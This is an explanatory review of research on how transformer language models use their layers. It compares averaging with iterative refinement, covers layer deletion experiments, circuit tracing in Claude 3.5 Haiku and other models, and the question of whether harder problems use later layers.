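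The case for averaging rests on a short calculation. Suppose the layers together have to add a vector $F$, and each of $\ell$ layers adds $(F+\varepsilon_l)/\ell$, where the errors $\varepsilon_l$ are independent and average zero. The sum is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{\ell}\frac{F+\varepsilon_l}{\ell}=F+\frac1\ell\sum_{l=1}^{\ell}\varepsilon_l.$$

If each error has expected squared length $\sigma^2$, the remaining error has expected squared length $\sigma^2/\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by limited depth falls as $1/\ell$.

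Layers can share a target in this way even if their updates look almost unrelated. If each error is three times as long as $F$ and perpendicular to it, two updates have a cosine of about $1/(1+9)=0.1$. Averaging the updates from 36 such layers reduces the error from 3 times the length of $F$ to about $3/\sqrt{36}=0.5$ times.

Averaging differs from sequential correction, in which each layer responds to the error left by the layers before it. If every layer halved the remaining error, ten layers would reduce it to about a thousandth. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces it only to about a third. Layers that average don't depend on what earlier layers have done, so their order matters little. Averaging therefore satisfies the conditions of small updates and similar work, but the layers don't correct one another. The lens readouts could still move steadily toward the final output, so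 readouts alone can't distinguish averaging from correction.

To estimate how the loss of real models depends on depth, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$L=L_0+A\,m^{-\alpha_m}+B\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell}+C\,D^{-\alpha_D}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's width, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants. They used 203 data points from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models, after excluding the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent $\alpha_\ell$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left the first and last layers out of the count. Both values are compatible with a $1/\ell$ dependence on depth.

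Depth and width are hard to separate in the fit because the deeper Chinchilla models are also wider. Their depth grows roughly as $m^{0.67}$, so a depth term of $1/\ell^{1.2}$ falls as about $1/m^{0.8}$, while the fitted width term falls as $1/m^{0.98}$. These curves are so similar that the fit could easily attribute some of the effect of width to depth, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues found cleaner evidence in small networks, which they trained with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random network with 128 layers. The exponent was close to 1 when each layer of the random network had its own weights, which kept the network from following a smooth path. It rose to 3, after enough training, when all the layers shared the same weights and the path was smooth. The value 3 also follows from theory. Each step of a smooth path has an error proportional to $1/\ell^2$, so $\ell$ independent errors add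 up to about $\sqrt\ell/\ell^2=1/\ell^{3/2}$, and the loss depends on the square of this, $1/\ell^3$.

However, the exponent alone doesn't rule out smooth dynamics. Networks that imitated a smooth path also had exponents near 1 early in training, or when sharply peaked target probabilities slowed learning. Language models often have to learn such probabilities. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is therefore important additional evidence for averaging, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same results.

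### Where the ensemble idea came from

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) proposed the ensemble view for image recognition. Information can go through a residual layer or bypass it, so a network with $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths from input to output. The earlier linear example with two layers has four paths, one for each term in its final sum: $x$, $W_1x$, $W_2x$ and $W_2W_1x$. In a nonlinear network, the paths don't correspond to separate terms, so counting them helps to visualize the network but doesn't give an exact decomposition.

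Deleting a layer from a residual network removes half of the paths, while deleting one from a network without residual connections breaks the only path. Veit and colleagues tested the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Deleting any one layer from VGG, a conventional network, reduced its accuracy to chance. Their residual network had 110 layers grouped into 54 modules, and deleting a single module usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose gradually as they removed more modules, reaching about 20% after ten, and as they shuffled the modules' order. An ensemble of separate networks would also get worse gradually as networks were removed.

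Short paths help explain why deleting one module does so little damage. A path through 10 of the 54 modules has an 81% chance of avoiding the deleted one, compared with 26% for a path through 40. Almost all of the training gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, although these make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time had an error of 5.96%, about the same as the full network's 6.10%.

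*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested whether parallel computation could replace depth. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer network with as many parameters. With eight layers, the error was 7.37%. So parallel functions could replace most of the depth on this task, but not all of it.

Greff and colleagues attributed the same tolerance for deleted and reordered layers to iterative refinement, so these results don't show that the layers average independent estimates. Veit and colleagues also say that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and that their layers are trained together.

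### Four stages in language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with a million tokens of text. When they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swaps did less damage than deletions, so the exact order of those layers seems to matter little. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions when its last two layers were swapped.

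From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines word pieces and nearby words into units | Early attention focuses on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Classifiers improve, but logit-lens readouts make little progress |
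| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and readouts approach the output |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unneeded features and adjusts confidence | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

If this account is right, layers may do similar work within a stage but different work across stages. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that averages over many tokens can hide how a model handles particular kinds of text.

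Later work supports the first stage most directly. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to study how Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of English words. They traced this process mainly to a single early layer. Attention first carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The feed-forward layer then combines that information with the last piece's embedding, so this process computes something new rather than adjusting a prediction.

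The evidence for the other stages is less direct. Slow progress in logit-lens readouts could mean the model is building features rather than predictions, but it could also mean the lens can't decode those layers. Csordás and colleagues also question how to interpret the decline in attention to the previous five tokens, since later layers may be gathering information from farther back.

Lad and colleagues tested for prediction ensembling by training classifiers to tell from neuron activations whether the next token ended in "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one. This shows that the information is spread over several neurons, but not that the model averages their predictions. The name "residual sharpening" doesn't always fit, because the predictions of some Pythia models become less certain in the last layers. Neurons that limit confidence may cause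 this.

### Circuits with intermediate results

Averages over many tokens and layers can miss a computation that only a few layers carry out on certain prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for such computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To complete a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin". The researchers could also manipulate this intermediate step. This is composition in the ordinary sense, because the model uses one result to find another.

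In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can help reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. They fixed the attention weights and normalization scales at their observed values so that the direct effects on a feature add up to its input.

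One of their examples comes from a smaller, 18-layer model, which completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The diagram of its computation shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word promote features for writing its first letter in the right position, and these promote features for writing "DAG".

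The transcoder could use a different mechanism from the original model. On a varied set of prompts, the 18-layer model with its feed-forward layers replaced by the largest transcoder gave the same top token as the original only half of the time. To analyse a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms could still differ. So they changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the diagram. The effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. The diagrams also can't explain why attention selected particular tokens.

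The diagrams also do not show how many layers a computation needs. A cross-layer feature can replace similar contributions from several layers, so one step in the diagram may correspond to many layers in the model.

The experiments on Gemma-3-4B-it give separate evidence of composition. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the representation of the state at the city's token after layer 21 of 34, the model usually answered with the new state's capital. So layers in the last third of the network must have helped turn the state into its capital, or passed the state to layers that did.

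This is compatible with the skipping experiments on Llama. A late layer that uses "Texas" to produce "Austin" would have a large effect on the current prediction but might have little effect on later layers or future tokens. A layer that only adjusted an existing prediction of "Austin" could have the same effects. So skipping can show that other layers don't reuse a late layer's output, but not that the layer computed nothing new.

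Csordás and colleagues accept that circuits can span several layers, but say they know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of composition, in which a mechanism sometimes produces the output directly and at other times provides input to another complex mechanism. The Dallas example isn't evidence of this flexibility, because it shows only that one step follows another on one kind of prompt.

Composition and averaging can also coexist. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and restored one intermediate vector at a time. Restoring vectors in two groups of layers helped recover the answer. Liu and colleagues think the first group retrieves information about the Space Needle and the second uses it to find "Seattle". The layers within each group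 might average their estimates, while the second group builds on the first group's result. In a deeper model, each group could have more layers. This explanation fits both the circuits and the small, similar updates, but restoring vectors on one prompt doesn't show that the layers within a group are averaging.

### Why studies disagree about difficulty

If models solve hard problems by composing more steps, harder problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

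$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

Here $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ affects later computation at future tokens. If three layers have $e_l$ values of 3, 2 and 1, the score is $(3+4+3)/6\approx1.7$. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, it is about 2.3.

The experiments used MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, and MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of facts. With 20 examples per level, the depth score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In a separate arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B used the tokens from all steps until about the middle of the network. It did not use later layers for later steps of the calculation.

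Lens studies, by contrast, often find that easier answers appear earlier. Gupta and colleagues found this for function words, and Curth and colleagues found it in some larger models for family stories with fewer steps. These findings and the contrasting result can both be right, because the layer at which an answer becomes the top prediction can vary even if every layer does the same amount of work.

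Suppose each layer raises the right answer's logit by 0.5 relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. On an easy question, the right answer starts 5 behind and ties it after 10 layers. On a hard question, it starts 8 behind and ties it after 16. Readouts after each layer would show a clear link between difficulty and depth. But skipping any one layer would lower the final difference by 0.5 on both questions, so this intervention would show no link.

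The depth score can also miss a real difference because it counts only effects on future tokens. If a hard question requires more late processing at the token where the model answers, the delay can appear in the readout at that token but not in the score.

Because the score is an average over layers, it can also miss a difference in how many layers two problems use. If an easy problem uses layers 10 to 20 equally and a hard one uses layers 5 to 25 equally, both score 15, although the hard problem uses almost twice as many layers. Curth and colleagues found this kind of widening in models fine-tuned on family stories. Patching showed that, for longer chains, the models began exchanging information between tokens earlier and finished later.

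The choice of problems also matters. Curth and colleagues argue that earlier studies defined difficulty loosely and combined results from many answer tokens. A hard mathematics problem may have a long written solution in which most tokens are easy to predict. In the family stories, the number of relations sets the difficulty, and the model must answer in one token. However, their patching tests used at most 30 stories of each length per model, and included only stories in which changing a relation also changed the model's prediction.

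Interventions can also show a stronger link than readouts. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention weights, the answers to short and long chains became readable at similar layers, but patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information for the longer chains. The readouts didn't detect this because they measured only the layer at which the answer became readable at the last token, not how many layers the model had used to gather the information for it.

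Whether harder steps use later layers also seems to depend on training. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and examined four examples by hand. In all the models, later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was strongest in a model that reuses the same layers, particularly when it had to learn only the answers and not the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic did little to change how the model used its layers.
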